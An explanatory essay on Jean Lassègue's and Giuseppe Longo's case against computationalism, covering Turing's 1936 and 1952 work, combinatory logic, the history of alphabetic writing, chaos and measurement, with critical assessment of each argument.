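# Jean Lassègue's arguments against equating thought with computation

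## What view does Jean Lassègue oppose?

Jean Lassègue, a French philosopher born in Paris in 1962, opposes computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that a mind is in essence a running program. He argues that computation is a human technique of writing, with limits that mathematicians have known about since the 1930s, and that many people now mistake it for the nature of the mind and even of the physical world. He works on the history of computing, on writing and on law, and much of his work concerns Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who in 1936 gave computer science its basic model of a machine.

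Lassègue trained in cognitive science, the field most closely associated with computationalism. A speaker's biography from the Council of Europe lists a master's degree in that subject (1990), a doctorate in philosophy (1994) and, from the same year, a permanent research post at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. In *L'actualité de Turing*, Lassègue (1996) examined inference in thought, calculation and biological forms together. He published books on Turing in 1998 and 2006. With Antoine Garapon, a French magistrate, he wrote *Justice digitale* (2018), a study of how digital technology affects the law.

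His other long-standing subject is Ernst Cassirer (1874–1945), a German philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. Cassirer used the term "symbolic forms" for language, myth, science and other ways in which people use signs to build a shared world. Lassègue (2020), in *Cassirer's Transformation*, traces the idea to a crisis in the sciences. Mathematicians had developed several geometries, and physicists had used a non-Euclidean one in relativity. Cassirer gave up on a single notion of objectivity and studied the various ways of making things objective. On this account, the natural and human sciences differ in how they build with signs, but they are not opposed. If signs are public and have a history, the same is true of any system for computing with them, so it would be odd to find that system ready-made inside an individual head.

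Lassègue developed much of the case against computationalism with Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician and computer scientist at the École normale supérieure in Paris. *What is Turing's Comparison between Mechanism and Writing Worth?* (Lassègue and Longo, 2012) examines Turing's passing remark that mechanism and writing are almost synonymous. *Actualité de Turing* (Longo and Lassègue, 2020) extends the argument to physics, biology and social life. Presses universitaires de France published their book *L'empire numérique* ("The Digital Empire") in March 2025.

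### The clerk and the machine

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the scanner together determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A table of rules lists these steps for every combination of state and symbol. Here is the table for a machine that swaps 0s and 1s.

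| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | A |
| A | blank | blank | none | stop |

If this machine starts in state A on the leftmost symbol of 0110, it reads 0, writes 1 and moves right, which leaves 1110 on the tape. The next three steps change the tape to 1010, 1000 and then 1001. The scanner then reaches a blank square and the machine stops.

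If the strip is read as a binary number, the machine has turned 6 into 9, and it will subtract any four-digit binary number from 15. The same strip can also be read as four yes-or-no answers, in which case the machine has reversed every answer. Nothing in the table favours either reading.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living, and Turing based this design on such a person rather than on machinery. He described a clerk working in pencil on paper squared like a child's arithmetic book. The clerk's next move depends only on the symbols in view and on his state of mind. Turing even imagined a clerk who does a single step each time he sits down. Longo and Lassègue emphasize this, along with the pronoun "he" in Turing's text. On their reading, the paper describes a man who makes himself a machine by setting aside whatever the symbols mean, rather than a machine that has become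 human.

The historical point is sound, and it matters for what Turing showed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, later writers have almost universally agreed that his machines capture every mechanical procedure a person could carry out on symbols. The 1936 analysis leaves open how much of thinking consists of such procedures. But the human origin of the concept of computation does not count against computationalism either, just as the human origin of counting does not make the planets less countable.

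The same paper also contains the best-known limit on computation. Each machine has a finite table, so one can in principle put all the machines that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s into a numbered list. One can then define a new sequence whose first digit is the opposite of the first machine's first digit, whose second digit is the opposite of the second machine's second, and so on. This sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so no Turing machine can print it, even though it is easy to define. Longo and Lassègue stress that computer science thus began with a negative result, a proof that something cannot be done.

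Lassègue relies most heavily on a further limit, which comes from the difference between the discrete and the continuous. A person on a staircase stands on the sixth step or the seventh, and can tell which by counting. On a ramp there is always another height between any two heights, and a tape measure gives only an interval, say between 41.2 and 41.3 centimetres. A Turing machine is like the staircase, because each square holds a 0 or a 1 and nothing in between. In 1950 Turing called such devices "discrete-state machines". Much of physics uses continuous quantities, as did Turing himself in a 1952 paper on how living things acquire their shapes. A computer can track a height on the ramp to as many decimals as its memory allows, so discreteness alone doesn't prevent useful simulation, but the computer always works on the list of decimals rather than the height itself.

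### The case for computationalism

Computationalists claim that the mind literally is a computing system, not just that it resembles one in some respects. They don't believe that the brain contains a paper tape, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they readily grant that a mind has senses and limbs, a finite memory and perhaps many processes running at once, some of them governed by chance. They need not even hold that the mind is programmable in the way a laptop is, so "a running program" is a convenient shorthand. Their claim concerns a level of description at which what makes something a case of thinking is its pattern of operations, whatever material carries them out.

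One reason to believe this is that the same program can run on different hardware. A machine made of silicon or brass could follow the rule table above, and so could a clerk. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are similar. A creature built quite unlike a human being might feel pain or have beliefs, which makes it hard to see how pain could simply be a particular state of human nerve tissue. The difficulty goes away if mental states depend on how a system is organised rather than on what it is made of. Colombo (2026) gives a present-day version of the argument in *Computational Theory of Mind*: if a brain computes by manipulating the rate and timing of nerve impulses, then silicon chips with the right organisation could carry out the same computation.

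Another reason is that computation partly explains how matter can reason. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, point out that symbols have a form as well as a meaning, and that rules can operate on the form alone. A device that turns any string of the form "P and Q" into "P" doesn't need to understand P or Q, yet it never derives a falsehood from a truth. One can break longer chains of reasoning into steps of this kind, each simple enough for a machine. Block and Rey extend the point beyond arithmetic and logic to induction and decision-making.

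The view also has testable consequences, which may be its greatest merit. Putnam's early version treated each mental state as a single state of a machine, with no internal structure. Ned Block and the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that this didn't explain why people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor later proposed that thinking operates on sentence-like symbols built from reusable parts, which would explain the pattern. A computational theory was thus tested against a fact about human thought and replaced by a better one. Fodor's version has problems too, since nobody has found sentence-like symbols in the brain, and rival computationalists prefer networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. Colombo still describes computationalism, the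 view Lassègue opposes, as the main paradigm in cognitive science, supported by the success of artificial systems and by computer models in psychology and neuroscience.

### Three claims that people run together

"The mind is a computer" can cover at least three different claims. Someone may mean that a computer can simulate thought, that is, reproduce what a thinker says or does. Someone else may mean computationalism proper, that thought is computation. A third speaker may have in mind pancomputationalism, the doctrine that everything in nature computes. (A milder form, which Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, call "limited pancomputationalism", says that every deterministic physical system computes some function.)

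A person can hold one of these views without holding the others. Simulating a storm makes nobody wet, and one can likewise accept that a program can reproduce intelligent conversation without accepting that it thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) opens with the ordinary opinion that calculators compute whereas rocks and raindrops do not, and a computationalist about minds can share that opinion. Pancomputationalism would be awkward for computationalists, because if a bucket of water computes, then "the mind computes" tells us nothing particular about minds. Colombo reports that several recent theories of physical computation set out to avoid this result.

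Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Successful simulation is not enough to establish this claim, which also doesn't depend on pancomputationalism. It does require a strong form of computationalism, in which performing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Someone could agree that thinking involves a great deal of computation and still reject strong AI because they think a mind also requires a living body, or symbols that mean something to whoever uses them.

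It helps to keep these apart when reading Lassègue, because he and Longo do not always do so. They spend much of their 2020 essay attacking pancomputationalism. They quote the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, who finds it easy to imagine a universe that behaves like a Turing machine, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who describes life as "randomly evolving software" and proposes to ignore bodies, metabolism and energy. Longo and Lassègue object that this picture leaves out measurement. They argue that people attach numbers and letters to nature by measuring it, rather than finding nature already written in them, and that measuring a continuous quantity always gives an interval. They also ask whether the fundamental constants of physics are computable numbers, meaning numbers whose digits a Turing machine could print one after another.

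That last challenge is less damaging than it sounds. The values of the speed of light and Planck's constant depend on the choice of units, and present-day units fix both exactly by definition. It does make sense to ask whether a pure number is computable, such as the fine-structure constant, which governs the strength of electromagnetic forces. But any interval, however narrow, contains both computable and uncomputable numbers, so no measurement could settle the question either way. The challenge is still fair as a point about the burden of proof, because physics has not discovered that the universe is a computation.

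Even a complete refutation of Wolfram's physics would not refute computationalism, because one could still accept Fodor's theory of the mind. Lassègue therefore needs an argument about thought in particular.

### Computation as a technique of writing

Lassègue's argument starts from the history of signs. De Glas and Lassègue (2020), in *Turing, from the Paradigm of Formal Writing to the Non-Written Emergence*, present computation as a new stage in the long history of writing. Lassègue and Longo, in *L'alphabet de l'esprit. Critique de la raison numérique*, an earlier draft of the 2025 book, put that history at fifty-three centuries, with the alphabet as a decisive step. They credit the underlying hypothesis to the historian Clarisse Herrenschmidt. They say that people project the computer back into the mind, as though the mind had always been one. In their view, this obscures the very long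 collective effort it took to make the digital (*le numérique*, their name for the joint product of writing, calculation and machines). It also reduces the human mind to whatever goes on inside a single person, which makes it look even more like a computer, usually an inferior one.

On this view, computation is an interface between people and phenomena. It "grasps only what pertains to the formal and discrete order", as Longo and Lassègue put it. A computationalist can accept the history and reply that thought might still belong to that order. The history explains how people could come to believe in computationalism if it were false, but doesn't show that computationalism is false.

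The draft's subtitle, "Critique of Digital Reason", uses "critique" in Kant's sense of an inquiry into the conditions that make a kind of knowledge possible, and so into how far that knowledge reaches, rather than in the sense of fault-finding. Lassègue and Longo adopt Kant's method, but they look for these conditions in history and society, whereas he looked for them in the faculties of an individual subject. They decline to be simply "for" or "against" digital tools. They wrote the book remotely, on a shared server and over video calls, and they acknowledge what computers have done for access to libraries, medical diagnosis, astronomy and climate forecasting. They say it would be a real error of method to forget all this.

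The comparison between mechanism and writing belongs to both Longo and Lassègue, but they bring different expertise to the work. Longo has proved results about the lambda-calculus, a formal system that can compute exactly what Turing machines can, and has since written on randomness and the theory of biology. Lassègue supplies the history of writing, the philosophy of signs, the interest in law and a close reading of Turing's texts. The citations in their 2020 essay help show who is responsible for what. They cite only articles that Lassègue wrote alone for an unusual interpretation of the imitation game, Turing's 1950 game of telling hidden players apart by text. They cite Longo and the mathematician Cristian Calude for the warning that very large databases are bound to contain meaningless correlations.

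## Why does he say that computers only rewrite signs?

In his 1950 article on machine intelligence, Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He added in brackets that mechanism and writing are "from our point of view almost synonymous". Lassègue and Longo devoted their 2012 paper to this aside because mechanism and writing seem too different to compare. They think Turing understood mechanism as both a branch of physics and an ideal of deterministic explanation for the natural sciences. Writing is a technology for recording information. People use it in every field, but it explains nothing by itself.

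Turing's machine checks a sequence of characters and replaces it with another, following rules that don't refer to what the characters mean. Lassègue and Longo call this rewriting, and they hold that all computing consists of it. In their 2025 book, they add that programs are themselves text. Before a computer runs a program, other programs rewrite it as a string of 0s and 1s, which then directs the rewriting of further strings. In their view, only measurement connects this rewriting with the physical world.

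Turing probably meant something narrower. He was discussing how to educate a machine, and in a computer that keeps its instructions in memory, writing a new instruction has the same effect as building a new part. Lassègue and Longo acknowledge that he never developed the comparison, so the larger thesis is theirs. They look to the history of writing to support it.

### Reading without understanding

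That history starts in Mesopotamia. According to the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, whom Lassègue and Longo cite, people there kept track of goods with small clay tokens, using one shape for a measure of grain, say, and another for a jar of oil. Later they sealed the tokens in hollow clay balls and pressed the shapes into the surface to show what was inside. The marks made the tokens redundant, and scribes later marked flat tablets instead. These early marks stood for things and quantities rather than the sounds of a language.

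The consonantal scripts of the Semitic languages record only some of the sounds in a word. In Hebrew, the letters ḥ-b-l can spell words for a cord, a pledge or a sailor, each with different vowels. Readers have to work out from the sentence which word the writer meant before they can say it aloud.

Greek writers gave the vowels their own letters, so readers no longer had to understand a text before they could sound it out. According to a passage quoted on hellog (2026), a blog about the history of English, even someone who doesn't speak the language can roughly reconstruct its sound. A person who has learned only the letters can read a page aloud and be understood by a Greek listener without understanding a word of it.

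If reading aloud takes only a table of letters and sounds, the reader doesn't need to understand the text. Lassègue and Longo therefore conclude that alphabetic reading could in principle be mechanised. Writing still required somebody to decide what to put on the page. They think that logicians mechanised this too in the twentieth century, by laying down explicit rules for getting new strings from old ones. A clerk could then write the next line of a proof without knowing what the proof was about.

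Cappuccio (2003), in *Traces of a Computational Mind*, had already compared the alphabet with the Turing machine. Both use a limited stock of characters that can be repeated without limit, and both arrange them in a single line under rules that don't depend on the characters' size, colour or material. Turing began his 1936 analysis with the clerk's squared paper, then dropped the second dimension, saying everyone would agree it wasn't essential. Cappuccio doubts that a mathematician in ancient Mesopotamia would have found this so obvious. In *Foundations as Superstructure* (2012), the mathematician Yuri Manin also traces formal languages to alphabetic writing, but he adds a second source, the positional number system, in which the 3 in 30 is worth ten times the 3 in 13.

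### Rewriting with K and S

Lassègue and Longo's prime examples of rewriting include combinators, a notation that the logicians Moses Schönfinkel and Haskell Curry developed in the 1920s. Two signs, K and S, are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can compute. Each has one rule:

- Kxy becomes x.
- Sxyz becomes xz(yz).

Here x, y and z stand for any expressions, and brackets make several signs count as one item. The K rule keeps the first of two items and deletes the second. The S rule copies the third item and places it after each of the other two. In the string SKKa, the S rule applies with K as both x and y, and a as z, which gives Ka(Ka). The first K is now followed by two items, a and (Ka), so the K rule deletes (Ka) and leaves a. The result is always the expression written in place of a. Anyone can carry out these steps by matching and copying shapes.

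The operational meaning of SKK is what it does under the rules. Its mathematical meaning is what it stands for once somebody interprets the signs in an independent structure, such as a collection of functions. Comparing SKK with SKS shows the difference. SKSa becomes Ka(Sa) and then a, so SKS also gives back whatever follows it. Yet no rule turns SKK into SKS, because the rule for S applies only when three items follow it, and here only two do. To say that both strings stand for the same function, one has to refer to functions as well as strings.

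In 1969 the logician Dana Scott used ideas from topology to build a structure in which every such string has a value. Longo later published work on structures of this kind. No machine can decide in general which strings have the same value there. If I is short for SKK, the string SII(SII) becomes I(SII)(I(SII)), then SII(SII) again, and so on without end. In Scott's structure, all strings that never yield even the beginning of a result share one value, "undefined". A machine that could always tell whether two strings have the same value could therefore compare any string with SII(SII) and tell whether it will ever yield anything. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church published results in 1936 that rule out such a machine. No machine can even list all the equalities that hold in the structure, whereas a machine can easily list all those that follow from the K and S rules, by applying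 the rules over and over.

So Lassègue and Longo are right that rules for rewriting don't capture all of mathematical meaning. But this may not separate people from machines, because no person has a general method for deciding these equalities either. Mathematicians prove particular ones, and a computer can check every line of such a proof if they write it in a formal system. Part of the limit doesn't depend on interpretation, since no machine can always tell whether the rewriting of a string will stop, and that question is about strings alone. The rules also fit the interpretation: Ka(Ka) and a have the same value, as do the strings before and after any other permitted step. Computationalists rely on this kind of fit between form and meaning when they explain how matter can reason.

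### A limit on systems of writing

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to make mathematics completely secure by turning it into a formal system, a set of signs with explicit rules for deriving strings from strings. He also asked for a mechanical procedure that would tell whether any given formula of logic is provable. Producing such a procedure would prove that one exists, but proving that none exists requires a definition of "mechanical procedure", because one has to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. Turing defined computation for this purpose. In their 2020 essay, Longo and Lassègue present the clerk and the uncomputable sequence as Turing's response to Hilbert's challenge.

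They place Turing's proof among other negative results that led to new mathematics, such as the ancient discovery that no unit, however small, exactly measures both the side and the diagonal of a square. They ask who today would dare to apply for several million dollars to prove that something is impossible.

Other definitions of computation appeared in the same years. Church's lambda-calculus works by substituting expressions into one another, while the theory of recursive functions builds up functions on whole numbers from a few simple ones. As *Typologies of Computation and Computational Models* (2013) recounts, Church's student Stephen Kleene showed that these two define the same functions, and Turing showed in 1937 that his own machines define the same functions as the lambda-calculus.

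Longo and Lassègue argue that the three definitions of computation agree because each is a system for transforming signs into signs, in the style that Hilbert had made familiar. On their reading, the definitions share an invariant of such systems, a feature that survives a change of notation, and it marks the limit of what this kind of writing can do. They use the word "mystics" for those who treat computation as something absolute that logicians happened to discover from three directions.

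The jibe is a little unfair. When Kurt Gödel called computability an absolute notion in 1946, he meant that it doesn't depend on the formalism one chooses, and Longo and Lassègue agree with that. They object to extending the claim from several written systems to things that nobody has written. They are right that the equivalence proofs don't justify this. But nobody has built a physical device that computes a function these systems can't, so the limit may well apply to more than written systems.

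This reading of the 1930s is easy to confuse with a more famous argument, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later took up. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system (one that never proves a contradiction) with enough arithmetic contains a sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and that minds therefore surpass machines. The usual objection is that we can see this only if we know that the system is consistent, and we may have no way of knowing that about a system complicated enough to rival a human mind. The system itself can also prove that if it is consistent, the sentence is true.

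The limit Lassègue and Longo describe applies to people too, whenever they work by formal rules as Turing's clerk does. Unlike Lucas's argument, theirs doesn't require people to see a truth that a machine cannot reach. This makes their position easier to defend but also weaker, because a limit on formal writing leaves open whether human thought goes any further. To argue that human thought does go further, they turn to the kinds of meaning that people share without writing.

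### Meaning before letters

Lassègue and Longo, in *L'alphabet de l'esprit*, hold that communities have to keep working out what their signs mean. A string of characters stays the same no matter who reads it, how fast, or where. Speech is more closely tied to its circumstances. "You're late" can be a reproach or a joke, and the hearer tells which from the speaker's tone, face and timing, and from what they can both see, but a transcript leaves out most of these cues.

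In *Le bébé, l'alphabet, l'IA*, a 2025 talk for anyone over fifteen, Bossière, Lassègue and Longo asked how a child who starts with no words or letters gets to the alphabet. Marie-Claude Bossière is a child psychiatrist who has written a book on babies and digital technology. They begin with feeding, at the breast or the bottle, when a baby sees the mother's face, builds up a sense of rhythm and silence, feels in step with the parent, and combines input from several senses. They say this is how a baby discovers the world, space and time. In the subtitle, they warn that people may destroy the link between perception and the making of meaning by entrusting it to machines. Their opening slide shows two pictures, one of a baby without contact and one of a baby eating with a smartphone.

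The talk describes how babies interact with their parents before they can read, which few people would deny, but it doesn't test a theory of that interaction. A computationalist could accept the whole description and add that coordinating with someone requires predictions about timing, which a brain might compute. The order of development also doesn't show that later abilities depend on earlier ones, since children walk before they do arithmetic and few people conclude that arithmetic depends on walking.

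Another difficulty is that language had discrete signs before it had writing. English speakers who have never seen a letter can still tell "bat" from "pat", and spoken languages build their words from a small stock of contrasting sounds. The speech that Greek scribes wrote down already had separate units. The contrast with gesture and rhythm is a good objection to the idea that written strings capture all of meaning, but it doesn't show that the discrete part of language lies outside the mind.

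### Does the alphabet matter?

A computer handles Hebrew, Chinese and Greek text the same way, by giving each character a number. It can copy, sort or search any of them as long as it can tell the characters apart, whether they stand for vowels, consonants or whole words. The symbols K and S in combinatory logic don't stand for sounds, and neither do digits. English and French speakers pronounce 7 differently but calculate with it in the same way. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century scholar who explained Indian numerals in Arabic, a language whose script normally leaves out short vowels.

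Turing's 1936 paper gives the alphabet thesis some support. He limited a machine to finitely many symbols, and he remarked in passing that Chinese "attempts to have an enumerable infinity of symbols". He evidently associated a small, fixed set of signs with European writing. But Chinese characters combine a limited set of strokes and components, so a machine with finitely many symbols can represent them too.

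The alphabet doesn't always make reading mechanical, either. An English speaker has to understand "lead pipe" and "lead singer" to pronounce them correctly. In the Middle Ages, Hebrew scribes added vowel marks, which let a person read a prayer aloud without understanding it. How mechanical reading can be depends on how fully a text records sounds, and this can vary within a single script.

It is also doubtful that the Greeks were the first to write vowels. According to Language Log's *The invention, development, and decipherment of writing*, scribes at Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, had three vowel signs in the thirteenth century BC, and vowels appear in a Phrygian inscription in what is now Turkey about a generation before they appear in Greek ones. Coulmas, in *Writing Systems*, links the added vowel letters to the use of a Semitic script for a non-Semitic language, which suggests that adding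 them was more a practical adjustment than an intellectual leap.

In the 1960s the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt helped found the theory that the alphabet transformed Greek thought, arguing that it allowed the Greeks to excel in culture and science. Goody (2006), in *La littératie, un chantier toujours ouvert*, said that they had been partly wrong. The Hebrew Bible and many important works in the Muslim world were written in consonantal scripts, and he judged China to have been ahead of the West in science from Aristotle's time to the Renaissance. He now gave more weight to writing materials and to freedom from religious control. Around the year 1000 the royal library at Córdoba, which had paper, held several thousand volumes, while the largest known library in the Christian world, at the monastery of St Gall, held 800. Klinkenberg and Polis (2018), in *On Scripturology*,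 object more broadly to treating other scripts as failed attempts at an alphabet, a view they find regularly "stained with ethnocentrism".

Lassègue and Longo can answer that they are writing the history of an idea. Herrenschmidt, whose work they start from, deals with the West and leaves out Chinese and Native American scripts. Hilbert, Church and Turing all grew up with alphabets, and long practice in separating the sound of a text from its meaning may have made it natural for them to picture reasoning as work on characters. The fact that computers can process Chinese today is not evidence against that.

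This reply preserves the historical claim but makes it a much weaker argument against computationalism, because the origin of a technique, such as counting, doesn't determine what the technique can describe. The historical claim is also still conjectural, since nobody knows whether logicians in a culture without an alphabet would have reached the same idea another way. Lassègue and Longo can leave out the Greek history and still maintain that computers only rewrite discrete signs. They would then have to show that thinking, or the living body that does it, depends on something that no such rewriting can reproduce.

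## Does Turing's work on biological form count against the mind as a computer?

Longo and Lassègue search Turing's later work for something that rewriting can't reproduce, and they begin with two passages from his 1950 article. In one, Turing wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. In the other, he said that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He added that discrete-state machines, such as digital computers, don't behave like this.

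Longo and Lassègue think the article, which most readers know as a defence of machine intelligence, contains two contradictory theses, that a discrete model can describe the mind and that it can't. The contradiction is less obvious in context, because Turing wrote the sentence about the nervous system as part of an objection to his own view, and then answered it. But he was right about the physics, which gives Longo and Lassègue their best chance of finding a real difference between computers and living things.

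### Errors that double

The logistic map is a rule that turns any number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376. If we write x as the square of the sine of an angle, each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Over 50 steps, an error of 10⁻¹⁵ grows about a million billion times and becomes as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. The rule is deterministic, but because of this sensitivity to initial conditions, someone who knows the starting number to fifteen decimal places cannot predict where the sequence will be after 50 steps.

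But a computer that starts again from the same stored number produces exactly the same sequence. Longo, in *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, contrasts this with a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. Nobody can release it twice from exactly the same position, because no measurement is exact. Differences too small to measure soon send the pendulum along a visibly different path.

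This is why Longo and Lassègue locate the gap between computation and nature in measurement. A computer has exact access to its data, whereas people know physical quantities only approximately. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that small disturbances have small effects, so approximate knowledge would be enough for prediction. Henri Poincaré found in the late nineteenth century that this assumption fails even for three bodies attracting one another by gravity. Longo and Lassègue note that Turing's electron example came about ten years before the work that led to the name "butterfly effect", and they would prefer "electron effect".

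Longo also argues that Turing was wrong to write that reasonably accurate knowledge of a discrete-state machine's state allows reasonably accurate prediction any number of steps later. He objects that approximate knowledge of the starting number isn't enough to predict a computer running the logistic map. But Turing was talking about physical machines. Rough readings of the voltages are enough to tell each 0 from a 1, so they would reveal the stored number exactly.

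### Unpredictable but computable

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen started from the same fact about measurement and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Szudzik recounts his argument in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012). Rosen reasoned that every measurement has finitely many digits, so whole numbers can represent whatever anyone observes. He proposed that computable rules on whole numbers describe every physical system. The logistic map shows why finite readings alone don't support this. Two starting numbers that agree to three decimal places soon give different readings, so no rule can derive the later readings from the first. Longo and Lassègue's point about measurement is a good answer to Rosen.

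The argument doesn't work as well against the logician Georg Kreisel's suggestion that the universe may be both continuous and computable. In the sense Szudzik describes, a function of a continuous quantity is computable if a machine can turn ever narrower intervals around the input into ever narrower intervals around the output. Fifty steps of the logistic map meet this condition. To get the result to three decimal places, a machine needs the starting number to about eighteen. An observer may be unable to measure that precisely, which limits what the observer can predict but doesn't make the process uncomputable. Szudzik regards it as an open question whether the laws of physics are computable.

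Wolfram describes organisms and brains as "computationally irreducible", which roughly means that there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. Longo and Lassègue also object that he never defines this idea rigorously for discrete processes in two dimensions. They cite a 2004 result by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that irreducibility can disappear when one describes a system in less detail. They accuse Chaitin, who studies evolution in "purely software organisms", of a dualism that ignores matter, and they compare believers in universal computation to religious literalists.

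The comparison is unfair to Chaitin, who states openly what his model leaves out. A biologist can ask whether the model helps explain evolution without supposing that animals are software. The objection to the claim that a planet "integrates a differential equation" is better. Even with only two planets orbiting a sun, the equations generally have no exact solution of the kind the phrase suggests, yet the planets move. People use equations to understand the motion, and the planets need not be solving them. Someone who thinks the mind is a computer can accept this point about planets.

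### How a pattern can start

In his 1952 paper, *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing asked how a nearly uniform embryo can develop a pattern. Diffusion, the spreading of molecules from crowded places to emptier ones, normally makes things more uniform. Turing found that diffusion can instead create a pattern when two substances react with each other as they spread.

*Les motifs et les structures du vivant* (2012) explains the standard version, in which one substance, the activator, promotes its own production and that of a second substance, the inhibitor. If the activator becomes slightly more concentrated in one place by chance, it produces more of itself and more inhibitor there. If the inhibitor spreads much faster than the activator, much of it leaves the area, so the peak keeps growing. The inhibitor that has spread prevents other peaks from forming nearby, so spots or stripes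 appear at fairly regular distances.

In a textbook example (not one of Turing's own), a and b are small departures from the uniform concentrations of activator and inhibitor. The reactions change a at the rate a − 2b and b at the rate 2a − 3b. Without diffusion, both departures die away.

Suppose the departures form a wave with evenly spaced peaks. Its wave number is 2π divided by the distance between peaks, and q is the square of that number. Diffusion at rate D flattens the wave at the rate Dq, so it flattens closely spaced peaks fastest. If the activator and inhibitor diffuse at rates D₁ and D₂, the matrix for the wave has the rows (1 − D₁q, −2) and (2, −3 − D₂q). The wave dies away if the sum of the diagonal entries is negative, as it always is here, and the determinant is positive. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two.

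| Diffusion rates (activator, inhibitor) | Determinant | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | q² + 2q + 1 | Positive for every q, so all waves die away |
| 1 and 20 | 20q² − 17q + 1 | Negative for q between about 0.064 and 0.786, so these waves grow |

In the second case, waves grow if their peaks are between about 7 and 25 units apart, and grow fastest at about 12 units. On a ring of tissue 36 units around, three peaks would therefore tend to appear. The reactions are the same in both cases, and the uniform state is stable without diffusion, so the inhibitor's faster spread causes the instability. These equations only describe how the pattern starts. As the peaks grow, effects that the equations leave out become important and can stop the growth.

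### Form without a program

The pattern in this example forms without any stored picture of it or instructions for making it. Longo and Lassègue find it striking that Turing, who had separated a machine's instructions from its physical parts in 1936, described matter taking shape without software. They contrast this with the view of DNA as a complete program for building an organism. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had proposed in 1944 that chromosomes contain a code for biological form, and the mathematician John von Neumann gave them a similar role in 1951. Longo and Lassègue think Turing wanted to refute this view, though they admit they are guessing. Their evidence includes his friend Robin Gandy's recollection that Turing disliked the biologist Julian Huxley's account of evolution, which centred on chromosomes.

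Turing did give genes a role, however. Longo and Lassègue quote him as saying that he was looking for a mechanism by which "the genes of a zygote may determine the anatomical structure" of an organism (a zygote is a fertilised egg). In his account, genes affect how fast the reactions go, so they could influence the numbers in the example above and, through them, the spacing of the peaks. His model shows that genes needn't contain a drawing of the body, but it leaves them plenty of control over development. Computer programs don't need such a drawing either. A few lines of code that apply Turing's equations will produce spots on a screen without describing a spot.

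Longo and Lassègue also value the 1952 paper because it offers a model, a proposal about what causes a process, which can turn out to be false. In the imitation game, by contrast, the machine only has to deceive an interrogator. Turing's model has had mixed success. According to *Les motifs et les structures du vivant*, scientists now use it to explain many natural patterns, usually with additions. In fruit-fly embryos, however, separate stretches of DNA control individual stripes or pairs of stripes, which looks more like a list of instructions.

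The distinction between modelling and imitating is a good reason not to treat a successful imitation as an explanation of thought. But it doesn't count against computationalism, because computational theories of the mind, such as Fodor's, can be models too.

### From organisms to ideas

Lassègue extends the argument from embryos to thought in a paper written without Longo, *L'évolution du constructivisme turingien* (2004). He argues that Turing's ideas of form and of mental act changed together. At first, "form" meant the formal, as in a formal system, and a mental act was a finite procedure that rewriting rules could model. When Turing turned to living things, a form became something that emerges from a process and then stabilises, and a mental act became the production of forms. Lassègue says that by describing how forms stabilise, Turing was also trying to describe how a mental act comes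 about. The English version of the title refers to the "morphogenesis of idea".

Lassègue had already proposed extending Turing's ideas to language and symbolic forms in a 2002 commentary on Longo's article. In *Réponse : continu vs. discret mathématiques et régimes de causalité*, Longo (2002) replied that he appreciated the attempt but wasn't competent to judge it. He added that he took no position on what the brain is or which mathematics describes it best, because he was only playing Turing's game with Turing's assumptions. Longo's mathematics therefore can't establish Lassègue's conclusion about thought, and he doesn't claim that it does.

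Turing saw a connection between how embryos grow and the brain's anatomy. In February 1951 he wrote to the zoologist J. Z. Young that an embryo has to be able to grow the structure of the brain, and that he hoped his theory would clarify what restrictions this imposes. This doesn't suggest that ideas form the way an animal's stripes do. Turing also hadn't given up on thinking machines. In May 1951, while working on morphogenesis, he said on BBC radio that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. Lassègue's proposal may still be a fruitful way to think about ideas, but it would need its own evidence, such as a mental process that behaves as the equations predict.

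### Turing's answer on continuity

Turing accepted that a discrete machine must differ from a continuous one, but argued that the interrogator in the imitation game, who sees only typed replies, can't take advantage of the difference. His example was a differential analyser, a machine that solves equations with continuously moving parts. Asked for the value of π, it might print a slightly different answer each time. A digital computer can't predict which answer the analyser will print, but it can choose at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

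Longo replies that one should restart both systems and compare the results. An ordinary simulation repeats itself exactly, while a double pendulum doesn't. If the programmer adds random numbers to hide this, Longo looks for other signs. He concedes that some very unstable systems are impossible to tell from a random sequence, and that a simulation with small random disturbances might pass for others. But in a simulation of a turbulent river, he expects these disturbances to break up whirlpools in ways that real water wouldn't. He bases this on experience with numerical methods and presents it as an unproved thesis.

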